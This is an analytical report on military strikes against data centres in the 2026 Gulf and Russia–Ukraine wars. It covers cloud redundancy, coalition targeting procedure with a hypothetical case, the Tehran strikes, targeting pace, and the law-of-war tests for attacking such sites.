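# Military strikes on data centres: planning, deconfliction, damage assessment and effectiveness

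## Data centres and the reasons for attacking them

A military strike on a data centre is a physical (kinetic) attack, with bombs, missiles or drones, on a building that houses servers and their power, cooling and network connections. A missile destroyed the Ukrainian government's reserve data centre in Kyiv in February 2022, according to RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»*, a Russian account of the later campaign. Commercial data centres became regular targets only in 2026, in two wars at once. Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March, and UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war* relayed a Bloomberg report that the United States and Israel had attacked data centres in Tehran. In September and October, Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centres. Because of the 2022 strike, the claim in Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in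 the Iran war* (2026) that physical attacks are unique to 2026 holds at most for attacks on private companies' sites.

### What the building contains

iPress' *Коли хмара стає мішенню. Майбутнє війни*, a Ukrainian translation of an article from *The National Interest*, lists the main parts of a large data centre: server halls, cooling plant, equipment that distributes electricity, switching gear for fibre-optic lines and backup generators. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from an American foreign-policy institute, adds the transformers, copper cable and magnets behind them, whose supply chains also limit how much computing a country can do.

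A conventional data centre may cover about 100,000 square feet (some 9,300 square metres), Mint reports, and sites for advanced AI can be much larger. The industry calls the biggest operators, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hyperscalers. *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (Desmarais, 2026) cites IBM's threshold of at least 5,000 servers for a hyperscale site.

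A data centre's systems depend on one another, so a site can stop working even if its servers are intact. An outsider who sees that a site has shut down can therefore infer little about how much equipment the owner has lost. The shutdown also doesn't show how many users are affected, because cloud providers seldom run an important service from only one building.

### How regions and zones share the load

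Cloud providers rent out computing capacity spread over many buildings. An availability zone is one or more data centres that the provider runs separately from others nearby, so that one zone can fail without the others. Several zones in one area make up a cloud region, which the provider sells as a single location. A careful bank keeps copies of its software and data in two or three zones of a region. If one zone fails, the provider's network sends requests to the others, and customers may not notice.

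A region can absorb the loss of a zone only if the surviving zones have room for the extra load. If a region has three equal zones and must survive the loss of any one, each can normally run at no more than two-thirds of its capacity. At that level, losing one zone fills the remaining two, and losing a second leaves the last zone able to carry only half of the region's work.

Redundancy also depends on the zones failing independently. If each zone has a one per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the probability that two particular zones both fail that year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. Failures caused by floods or faulty switches are close to independent, but the calculation no longer holds when an enemy deliberately attacks several sites. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributes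 the severity of the Amazon outage to the failure of the standard redundancy model when the attacks damaged several sites at the same time.

Customers can gain further protection by keeping a copy of their data in another region, perhaps in another country. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that a data centre can serve a state from outside its borders. Many customers never arrange such a copy because it costs money, and data-localisation laws, which require certain information to stay in the country, prevent some from keeping one abroad. Russia's laws are strict, whereas much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure runs on Amazon's cloud and can move abroad quickly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*. Moving data within Russia requires spare capacity there,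 and TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* cites an industry estimate that customers already occupy nearly 90 per cent of the country's cloud resources.

### Clusters that train AI models

A general cloud site serves thousands of unrelated customers and mostly runs small, independent jobs, such as processing a payment, searching a map or loading a web page. A training cluster usually serves a few teams at one company. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its output fits the training data. Thousands of specialised chips share the work of each adjustment and exchange results before the next one starts, so they need very fast links and are mostly placed close together. Mint points out that edge computing, which puts small facilities near users, can relieve central sites of some tasks but cannot replace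 the large clusters that training requires.

A partly trained model is easier to save than the cluster it is being trained on. Developers store copies of the model, known as checkpoints, at intervals during training. If a strike destroys the cluster but a recent checkpoint survives at another site, they lose the work done since that checkpoint and the time it takes to find another cluster. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* warns that even the slightest disruption to an AI data centre can have long-term consequences for training. That seems too strong for a brief power cut, but it is plausible if a cluster is destroyed and no replacement is available.

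Replacing lost computing capacity depends on the supply of advanced chips, which are scarcer than ordinary servers and subject to export controls. The Yandex sites that Ukraine struck in October housed supercomputers with Nvidia A100 processors, American-designed chips that Russia has struggled to obtain since 2022, according to Mint. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) adds that Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity before the drone strikes.

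Running a finished AI model is less tied to one site than training it, because the operator can copy the model to any site with suitable chips, much like other cloud software. Armed forces use finished models in current operations, so losing a training cluster would set back future models long before it affected those operations. One campus may train models, run them and host other cloud services. The Yandex site at Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers, as The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* reports, and the October strikes on Yandex also interrupted banking and taxi apps. *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, discusses a more concentrated future in which a large share of economic activity depends on a few dozen AI megacampuses.

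### Four aims, four tests

Attackers' stated motives are a poor guide to the purpose of a strike. Iran's Revolutionary Guards told state media that the March attacks aimed to identify the role of Amazon's sites in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Russia's defence ministry gives similar reasons for its strikes. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (CNews, 2026), from a Russian technology news site, repeats the ministry's claim that a data centre in Dnipro helped Ukrainian forces process intelligence and satellite images. There is little independent evidence for these claims. The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the Amazon sites had military users, and unknown whether the attacks had hindered any army. Separating the results an attacker might want is more useful, because each must be measured differently.

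When an attack aims to interrupt a service, the measure of its effect is how many users lost the service, and for how long, after the operator had moved whatever it could. Damage to buildings is a poor proxy for this. A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, but only about one customer in twenty was affected because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*). Connections into people's homes are harder to reroute, and the late-September strikes left about 100,000 households offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

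An outage can also stop one kind of work while another continues elsewhere. After the Yandex strikes, LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), a Ukrainian commentary, claimed that the destruction was blocking Russian bots, and cited analysts who had seen less activity from networks spreading propaganda about Ukraine. Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026), which draws on the internet company's own traffic data, found that Yandex's search crawling stopped but that malicious bots moved to other networks. Both findings could be true, since the first concerns posts and the second traffic, but Cloudflare's is the better evidence on whether the bots stopped operating.

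How long an outage must last depends on the attacker's purpose. A few hours may be enough to deprive a headquarters of information during one operation, but wearing down an economy requires an outage that lasts longer than it takes to move the data centre's work to other sites.

An attack meant to destroy data succeeds only if no usable copy survives anywhere. A peacetime data-centre fire in Strasbourg in March 2021 took down more than 3.6 million websites, and many customers lost their data for good because their backups were in the same building, according to the German broadcaster DW. Yandex says it lost 2.84 per cent of the customer data affected by the October strikes and recovered the rest, with no losses among customers who had switched on its backup tools. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports these figures, which come from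 the company alone. The percentage doesn't show how important the lost data was. It could have been old test files or a firm's only set of accounts, and Yandex has not disclosed how many customers it belonged to.

One reason to attack a data centre is to remove compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs software, especially AI models, for months or years. The loss is the capacity removed multiplied by the time it is out of action, less any replacement capacity the owner finds. If a cluster of 1,000 chips is out of action for six months, the gross loss is 6,000 chip-months. If the owner can rent 600 equivalent chips after the second month, the net loss is 2,000 chip-months for the first two months and 1,600 for the other four, or 3,600 in all. Public reports almost never include these numbers and give forecasts instead. The New Indian Express reported that most experts expected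 repairs to the Russian sites to take months, if not years, and one activist said that the strikes had set Russia far behind in the AI race. Mint calls the long-term effect uncertain, and the evidence does not support a firmer conclusion.

The effect of a strike also depends on whether the computing capacity was already in operation. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presents the October strike on Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, as a blow to the country's AI plans, but Mint describes the site as still under construction. If Mint is right, the strike removed future capacity and perhaps very little that was already running.

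Attacks on data centres may be meant to coerce a government or its investors. They succeed if they change a decision, which may have little to do with the physical damage. Asia Times' *What Iran’s Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) suggests that Iran may have been punishing the United Arab Emirates for its ties with the United States. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* quotes Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations, who sees the threats as an attempt to raise the cost of conflict with Iran. Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer, paused its Middle East investments after an attack damaged one of its sites, according to *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026). But Gulf governments remained committed to AI in August, Goldman writes, though insurance had become more expensive and harder to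 get. Getting a developer to pause investment is a much smaller achievement than changing a state's alliances, and the developer may be reacting to the war in general rather than to attacks on data centres.

### The attacks of 2026

The table lists the main reported attacks and who confirmed or claimed each one. An owner's confirmation is stronger evidence than an attacker's claim, since an attacker has reasons to exaggerate.

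| Date | Attacker | Place | Confirmed or claimed by | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Iran | Amazon: two sites in the UAE, one in Bahrain | Amazon; Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Desmarais |
| March | United States and Israel | Tehran | Press reports | UNN |
| April | Iran | Amazon, Bahrain | Press reports | Goldman |
| July | Russia | Kyiv | Press reports | RTVI |
| 21 July | Iran | Amazon, Bahrain | Iran; Amazon declined to comment | Goldman |
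| By 17 September | Russia | BeMobile, Kyiv | Cloud firms with servers there | RTVI |
| 17 September | Russia | De Novo, Kyiv | Press reports | RTVI |
| 20 September | Russia | BeMobile, Kyiv, again | Russian defence ministry | RTVI |
| 23 September | Russia | New Telco and United DC, Kyiv | Russian defence ministry | CNews |
| 24 September | Russia | Kyivstar and Parkovyi, Kyiv | Russian defence ministry | RTVI |
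| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup and Cosmonova, Kyiv | Russia (Datagroup); Cosmonova | RTVI |
| 27 September | Russia | Vodafone and Omega Telecom, Kyiv | Russian defence ministry | RTVI |
| Early October | Russia | UkrSibbank, Kyiv | Russian defence ministry | CNews |
| 8, 9 and 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex: Sasovo, Kaluga, Vladimir | Yandex | LB.ua |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Sberbank | LB.ua |
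| 18 October | Ukraine | VKontakte, St Petersburg | Press reports | The New Indian Express |
| October | Ukraine | Federal Tax Service | Press reports | TechRadar |
| 2 December | Russia | Dnipro | Russian defence ministry | CNews |

Goldman dates the initial attack on the Bahrain site to 30 April, but Amazon had already reported damage in Bahrain in March, so the April date may be wrong. Accounts of the attacks in Tehran also differ. UNN describes data centres linked to the Revolutionary Guards, while 凤凰网's *美伊战事新变化* (2026), a Chinese report that relays CNN, mentions a bank's data centre.

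Totals vary even more, because there is no agreed definition of a single attack. Goldman counted at least five data centres hit in the Gulf war by early August. LB.ua reports that six of the twelve large sites of Yandex, VK and Sberbank were struck in October, whereas The New Indian Express names five. The table lists about 20 attacks if each day counts as one, and about 26 if each named facility does. The total would be higher still if it included telephone companies' offices and equipment buildings, several of which Russia hit in the same weeks.

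## How a coalition plans and approves a strike

The attackers of 2026 have published little about how they chose their sites, but Western armed forces publish the procedure they are supposed to follow. In this procedure, called the targeting cycle, staffs propose, check and rank targets before a commander approves them. The American version is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), and NATO's is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). Both divide the work into six phases, some of which can run at the same time. US commanders must follow their doctrine unless they judge the circumstances exceptional, so it describes what they should have done in Iran but doesn't prove that they did it.

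### From objective to assessment

The cycle starts with an objective. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, sets priorities and decides who may approve targets on his behalf. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat and all must agree, first approves the rules of engagement and the sets of targets that commanders may consider. A data centre can be excluded at this stage because nobody has asked for the effect its loss would have. Setting back a country's AI research by a year, for example, is a political objective, unlike an ordinary military one such as blinding an air-defence headquarters for a night. A commander whose orders don't include that political objective has little basis for proposing a training cluster as a target.

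The next step is target development. Intelligence analysts study an enemy system as a whole, then its parts, to work out what kind of action would produce the effect the commander wants and how long it must last. The air, land or naval command that nominates a target must show how attacking it would help. A plan that needs a cloud service offline for a week may fail at this stage, because the operator can move the work to another zone.

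American staffs then vet and validate the nomination. In vetting, intelligence agencies check the facts about the target. In validation, the commander or his delegate confirms that the target still serves the objective and complies with the law and the rules of engagement. Military lawyers advise on this but don't decide. Weak intelligence, a legal objection or an entry on the no-strike list can each stop the nomination. Some lawful targets go on a separate restricted list, and forces may attack them only under stated conditions.

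Before the commander decides, planners compare the means available, and they may find that none can achieve the intended effect with acceptable harm to civilians. The remaining target nominations go into a single ranked list. In the American system, the air operations centre usually drafts the list, the joint force commander approves it, and the centre then assigns the missions. Targets that could cause diplomatic repercussions if struck, or that carry a high risk to civilians, need special handling and may be referred to ministers or heads of government. A target that passes every check may still have to wait if too few aircraft are available that day.

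Once the commander has assigned forces, the unit plans its mission, and commanders can still call it off if the situation changes. After the strike, staffs assess the result, and the commander decides whether to attack again, move on or revise the objective. Most of this describes deliberate targeting, which is used for targets known in advance. Dynamic targeting is used for targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. A data centre is a fixed building, so in principle there is time for the slower, deliberate procedure.

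### What partners can refuse

A coalition has no single government to settle disputes, and each member brings its own rules. When NATO adopted its 2021 doctrine, the United States recorded ten reservations, including one that preserved its right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations. In another, it rejected a requirement that a gender adviser review targets before validation, because American practice requires review only by intelligence, operations and legal staff. In the same edition, NATO dropped vetting from its procedure because it considers vetting a national responsibility. NATO has a targeting centre at Molesworth in England, which prepares files on targets and coordinates support from members, but a member may still want its own analysts to check the facts.

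Members therefore keep separate target lists. A government may hold back targets that it intends to strike alone, or that would reveal a secret source. Allies also disagree about who can be a target. In NATO (2016), the United States objected to targeting "a range of actors" because US forces target only a named adversary in an approved plan. The 2021 edition limited targets to the adversary, but Germany recorded that it still held the broader view, which also covers non-violent measures such as information campaigns. Allies could therefore disagree about whether a data centre in enemy territory is a target if it belongs to a company from a neutral country.

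A national caveat limits what a coalition member's forces, bases or intelligence may be used for. Such a limit can become blurred, as Australia's role in the Iran war shows. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, reports that Australia took no part in the initial strikes but later sent an early-warning aircraft to protect allied airspace in the Gulf. Australian submariners were also serving aboard an American submarine during combat. The Australian government could call its aircraft's mission defensive, but it had less control over what the submarine did.

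Governments have long enforced such limits by placing an officer in the coalition's headquarters who can refuse a mission on their behalf. Soldiers call this officer the red card holder. NATO removed the term from its doctrine in 2021, but the doctrine still has a section on national approvals and requires targeting to comply with the laws of the countries that supply troops. A red card normally withdraws one country's contribution and leaves the target on the list. If another member can strike the target with its own aircraft, the mission may go ahead a few days later.

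A refusal to allow the use of a base or an air route can be harder to get round. NATO doctrine requires a host country's consent for targeting activities on its territory, and American military lawyers must advise on agreements with host nations. When the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, France and Spain refused overflight, so American bombers based in Britain had to take a far longer route around them.

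Secrecy causes delays that are less visible. The country that collected the intelligence usually decides who else may see it, so one partner may have to approve a strike based on another's summary. Software can also accidentally prevent partners from using each other's data. The Cove warns that American battle-management systems will discard Australian sensor data as untrusted if it lacks the right labels.

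### NATO's approvals over Kosovo

NATO's 78-day air war against Yugoslavia in 1999 is the best-known case of targeting by a large coalition. The council of 19 governments approved broad categories of target in phases, starting with air defences. It never formally authorised the final phase, a general attack on targets across Yugoslavia. Instead, the allies let Javier Solana, the secretary-general, widen the existing phase, which spared hesitant governments a vote.

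Individual buildings then needed approval from national governments. President Clinton reviewed some sensitive targets, and the British and French governments examined others. President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the survival of bridges in Belgrade. The United States also planned its stealth aircraft and cruise missile missions separately from the rest of the alliance, and the French defence ministry later complained that Washington had run part of the war outside NATO's chain of command. The US General Accounting Office concluded in *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001) that the need to hold the alliance together had led to departures from American doctrine.

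The strike on Serbian state television has the most in common with an attack on a data centre. Human Rights Watch, in *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* (2000), reported that NATO had planned it for 12 April and postponed it because France objected. NATO bombed the building on 23 April and killed 16 people, but the station could transmit from elsewhere and resumed broadcasting within hours, which removed most of the military benefit. The allies disagreed mainly about whether the building was a proper target. With a commercial data centre, they would also have to establish what it was being used for.

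### Why data centres are hard to clear

A satellite image can show that a building is a data centre, but not whose software is running there. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told Goldman that military data centres "don't carry a sticker". One site can also hold both military and commercial work. Even the building's owner may know only which companies rent space there, because those companies can resell capacity and encrypt their data.

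A company's military contract doesn't prove that a particular data centre does military work, though attackers may treat it as proof. Iran justified its July strike on Amazon's site in Bahrain by saying that the company provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon does share a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but the contract doesn't show that any of the work runs in Bahrain. If the contract were enough, an attacker could justify striking any site the four companies own.

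Allies also differ on what to do when the evidence is incomplete. When there is doubt, NATO doctrine presumes that a normally civilian object isn't contributing to military action. The United States rejects that presumption because it may require more certainty than combat allows. Two members could therefore agree on every fact about a commercial data centre and still reach opposite conclusions.

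A large data centre in an enemy capital may also have foreign tenants, such as a neutral country's airline or a coalition member's bank. Cloud companies keep their customer lists confidential, so a government may have to ask its own firms whether they rent space there, and each enquiry risks revealing the plan. A government that doesn't ask may learn after the strike that it helped destroy its own citizens' records. Either way, the site is likely to become a sensitive target that ministers must approve.

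Intelligence about cloud software also goes out of date quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the military software in a building has a 3 per cent chance of being moved elsewhere each day. The chance that it is still there is about 65 per cent after 14 days (0.97 to the power of 14) and about 40 per cent after 30 days. An operator that expects an attack may move everything in one night. A three-week-old report about a training cluster may still be sound, because its chips are hard to move, but a report of the same age about a headquarters' cloud software may be worthless.

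### An invented case

In a hypothetical coalition of three states, Arden leads and supplies most of the aircraft, Brevia provides the air bases, and Corland has the best intelligence. The commander, an Ardenian, wants to stop the enemy's air-defence network from processing data during a two-day operation. Corland reports that the network's software runs in a commercial data centre with 200 other tenants.

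| Day | Step | What happens | State of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objective | The commander sets the aim | Site eligible |
| 4 | Development | Corland shares a summary but not its source | Arden nominates the site |
| 6 | Review | Arden accepts the summary; Brevia asks for the evidence | Delayed |
| 9 | Intelligence release | Corland shows Brevia an edited version | Review resumes |
| 10 | Tenant check | Brevia finds a neutral state's bank and its own national airline | Sent to ministers |
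| 13 | National approval | Brevia allows use of its bases if intelligence less than 48 hours old confirms the military use | Approved with a caveat |
| 15 | Assignment | Arden assigns aircraft for day 17 | Scheduled |
| 16 | Final check | Corland reports that the software left on day 12 | Dropped |

Waiting for Corland's evidence and for Brevia's ministers took three days each. Without these delays, the aircraft could have flown on day 11, a day before the software moved, so an Ardenian general would probably blame his partners for losing the target. But only Brevia's condition forced anyone to check the target, and a strike on day 17 would have damaged the systems of 200 tenants without affecting the air defences.

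On day 6 Arden could instead have dropped its request for Brevia's bases and sent long-range aircraft from home. Brevia could not have stopped that mission, although it could have closed its bases to later ones. On day 16 Arden could also argue that the building's servers are worth destroying whatever they are running. But Brevia's ministers agreed to help interrupt an air-defence network, and removing computing capacity is a different objective, so the request would have to go back to them, and they would have good reason to refuse.

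### The strikes in Tehran

The first well-documented strike on an Iranian data centre came on 11 March. The Jerusalem Post reported that it hit the data centre of Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays the salaries of much of Iran's military and the Revolutionary Guards. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) calls the site a digital security centre and says a missile destroyed it while the bank was processing military pay. American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* notes that Iran International has Saudi ties, and cites Iranian state television as reporting that several employees died. According to a Reuters report carried in ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026), the Iranian news agency Mehr mentioned only an administrative building.

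All these accounts agree that the strike hit a building belonging to Bank Sepah, but the building's purpose remains in dispute. The strike's effect is also hard to isolate, because an apparent cyberattack had disrupted Sepah and another state bank, Melli, the day before, and online banking at both was still down on the day of the strike. Melli's outage shows that a bank could lose its online services without losing this building, so Sepah's outage can't be used to measure the missile's effect.

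A strike hit the information and communication technology centre of Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading engineering school, probably on Monday 6 April. An open letter from the university's president says it happened in the early hours of that day (Sharif University of Technology, 2026), and the Associated Press also reported a Monday morning strike (*Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, Arab Times, 2026). The Iranian agency Fars, as relayed by the Turkish outlet Anews, dated the attack to the evening of Sunday 5 April.

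Evidence of the damage doesn't come only from Iranian media. An Associated Press team visited the campus, where an economics professor told them that all the university's web services were down. The extent of the loss is less certain. In a video recorded at the scene, the president spoke only of damage to a building, but he wrote in his letter that the attack destroyed servers and decades of research data. Hearst (2026), in *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*, quotes a student who worked at the centre as saying that most of its equipment was gone. Nobody outside the university has published an inventory.

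Claims about the centre's role in AI come from Iranian sources. Fars said the centre supported the national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*, which draws on another Iranian agency, describes it as the platform's main hub. According to the article, officials had brought all domestic AI projects into the platform by late 2024. If so, a single strike may have interrupted much of Iran's public AI work. But officials had reasons to exaggerate the platform's reach before the war and the country's loss afterwards, and neither report gives the number of chips at the centre. The university's president said staff had spent two years training models in Persian, but it is unclear whether copies survived elsewhere.

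Neither the United States nor Israel is known to have given a reason for hitting this building. Israel had said in general terms that it would attack military infrastructure inside Iranian academic institutions, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) reports that the United States, the European Union and Britain had sanctioned Sharif over alleged cooperation with military and nuclear bodies. Those allegations make a military motive plausible, but they concern the university as a whole and don't show what its data centre was doing in April 2026. Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) suggests, citing only unnamed reports, that the target may have been computers used for defence research. The student who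 spoke to Hearst said that the centre built data services for universities across the country and had no military connection.

The likely reason for attacking Bank Sepah is clearer. Asia Society says the bank's alleged military ties made it a target, and the timing during a pay run fits that explanation, but neither government appears to have confirmed it. Goldman describes an American attack on one Iranian data centre as a response to Iran's strikes on its neighbours, again without official confirmation.

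It is also unclear how the United States and Israel divided the strikes between them. Most reports call the attacks "US-Israeli". Goldman attributes one to the United States alone, and NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* (2026) says American or Israeli forces hit a data centre in Tehran in March. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* (2026) records more than 50 Israeli strikes over two days that month on targets in northern and central Iran, the area that includes Tehran. Missile sites were among the targets. But the report treats the American and Israeli campaigns as one combined effort, and its strike count doesn't establish whose aircraft hit the bank or the university, or whether either government could have vetoed the other's choice of target.

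### 340 targets a day

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in May that American forces had used Maven, a software system that gathers and analyses battlefield data, in strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) takes the figure from the trade publication Breaking Defense. The average is about 342 targets a day, or roughly one every four minutes. If the count began with the campaign's first strikes on 28 February, the thirty-eighth day was 6 April, the day of the attack on Sharif.

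Other official figures don't fit this one. The Cove cites an American admiral's count of more than 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day, and a Pentagon briefing's figure of 15,000 in the first 13 days. The Pentagon figure is higher than the 38-day total, so they can't both be correct counts of the same targets. It may include Israeli strikes or count weapons separately, but The Cove doesn't explain it. The daily average is therefore best read as a rough guide.

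The Cove also calculates that some 900 strikes in the first 12 hours left less than 48 seconds for human review of each. That figure is the average gap between strikes, and would equal the review time only if one person had checked every target in turn after the war began. But many people work in parallel. American regional commands also keep databases of targets for their war plans, so much of the checking may have taken place months or years earlier.

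A better estimate starts with the number of targets in preparation. An American air tasking cycle, from the commander's guidance to the missions themselves, typically takes about three days. At 342 targets a day, staffs would have roughly 1,000 targets in hand at any time. Assuming each target needed eight hours of work from analysts, planners and lawyers combined, the total would be about 2,700 hours a day, or some 230 people on 12-hour shifts. A large headquarters could find that many staff, so the pace alone doesn't prove that review was careless.

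The reported pace leaves little room for difficult cases. In the 16 days the invented coalition spent on one building, a campaign at that pace would have struck almost 5,500 others. A commercial data centre with foreign tenants needs far more than eight hours, much of it spent waiting for other governments to answer. Software can assemble a file faster, as Stanley said of Maven, but it can't get a partner's cabinet to meet sooner. Files prepared before the war save time only if they are still accurate, and a data centre can change tenants without looking any different from outside.

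Speed also puts pressure on the smaller partner. A second article on The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian officer with 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's AI system, and a lawyer with 30 seconds to advise. Published Australian doctrine doesn't yet cover how to handle such a recommendation, so the officer must ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. He answers to Australian law whatever the ally's rules allow. In 90 seconds he might be able to confirm that a missile launcher was still where the ally said it was, but he couldn't find out who was renting servers in a data centre. For a data centre, his only safe answer would be to refuse or to ask for more time.

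## When the law of war permits an attack on a data centre

Military lawyers check a proposed target against the law of armed conflict, which binds every side no matter who started the war. For a data centre, the main question is whether it is a military objective. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, sets a two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either part is civilian, and forces may not attack it. Many data centres are described as "dual-use", but the law has no such category, so the same test applies to them.

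Russia and Ukraine have both joined the treaty, so it binds them in their war. Not all the states involved in the Gulf conflict have joined. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain are parties, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, but Iran, Israel and the United States are not. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, therefore applies customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice whether or not they have signed a treaty. Customary law uses the same two-part test, which the Pentagon's law-of-war manual repeats.

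Whether a state has joined the treaty matters more for retaliation. Article 52, reprinted in *Additional Protocols (1977) to the Geneva Conventions (1949) (Extracts)* (2022), also forbids reprisals against civilian objects, and the United States doesn't accept that customary law contains a ban that broad. Under Article 52, Ukraine can't defend its October strikes on Yandex as a reprisal for Russia's September strikes on Kyiv, because each site had to be a military objective in its own right.

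### Four kinds of site

A data centre that serves only an army is the easiest case. Storing intelligence, supporting operational planning and running military AI all count as effective contributions, and the threshold for this part of the test is fairly low, according to Just Security. But government ownership isn't enough. A site that held only the personnel files of park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers would contribute nothing to the fighting. Past work isn't enough either. If a cluster trained a targeting model that the army now runs on other machines, destroying it offers no advantage unless the army will need it again.

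The legality of attacking a shared cloud site depends on whether military work runs in that particular building. Just Security argues that a contract between the cloud company and an army doesn't settle this. But Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that a contract for military use of the equipment can be enough evidence of how an enemy intends to use it. That is reasonable if the contract names the site, but not if it is a company-wide contract such as Amazon's with the Pentagon.

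Once an army uses part of a building, the prevailing view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, still doubt that forces could lawfully bomb it, because a bomb can't hit only the military servers, so the attack may be indiscriminate. SMEX, a digital-rights group in Beirut, says data centres should not be lawful targets at all, which is more a proposal to change the law than a description of it.

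Lawyers also disagree about how backups affect the military advantage of a strike. If an army's software can restart in another zone within minutes, a strike may achieve little. UNIDIR maintains that the attacker must assess the advantage without regard to any backup. Just Security considers the advantage smaller but still definite, so it counts for less against the civilian harm. Alcala and Nasu think backups might leave no definite advantage. Their view fits the treaty's wording best, because Article 52(2) bases the test on the circumstances at the time, which include a working backup.

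A cluster that trains civilian AI models has no military use at present, so an attacker has to rely on its purpose, meaning its intended future use. Alcala and Nasu suggest that unusually powerful computers could qualify as military objectives before any army has used them, if the enemy could turn to them for work such as battlefield simulation. The Pentagon's manual even refers to "intended or possible use in the future", as Mark Lattimer points out in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026). Just Security applies a stricter test, requiring near certainty that armed forces will use the site. The stricter test is more convincing, because almost any large cluster could do military work, and hardly any would remain civilian if possibility were enough. A defence ministry's booking of time on the cluster would be evidence of its purpose, but the speed of its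 chips would not.

The attacker must then show a definite advantage, which is hard if destroying the data centre would only delay future AI models. Under the Pentagon's manual, the advantage need not be immediate, but it can't be hypothetical. The treaty commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise rules out attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages". Ukraine's strikes on Yandex's supercomputers would be easier to justify if Russia's army was using them or was about to than if the aim was to slow Russian AI in general. American doctrine accepts some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil that pays for it. A government might try to extend this to AI companies, but many other states reject the doctrine even for oil.

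A data centre under construction can also qualify as a military objective only by its purpose, meaning its intended future use. One ordered by a defence ministry probably qualifies, particularly if it will open during the war, but a commercial one probably does not unless the attacker knows that the army will be a tenant. Ukraine would need evidence of planned military use to justify its strike on Sberbank's data centre at Balakovo, which Mint described as unfinished when it was hit. Harm to civilians is much easier to assess at an unfinished site, because it has builders but no customers or records to lose.

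### Weighing the harm to civilians

A data centre can be a military objective and still be unlawful to attack. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for comparing such different things, so a commander must judge using the information reasonably available beforehand. Canada declared when it joined Additional Protocol I that facts which emerge later can't be used to judge the decision.

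Governments disagree about which harm the commander must count. The United States and Israel treat a whole shared building as a military objective, so they don't count damage to the civilian servers inside, while the ICRC does. The table compares the two approaches, mainly as Just Security describes them.

| Expected harm | United States and Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or injuries among civilian staff | Counts | Counts |
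| Damage to civilian buildings nearby | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to civilian servers in the building | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Loss of civilian records on those servers | Doesn't count | Counts if data is an object |
| Deaths because a hospital loses its systems | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Payment apps offline | Doesn't count unless physical harm follows | Doesn't count unless physical harm follows |

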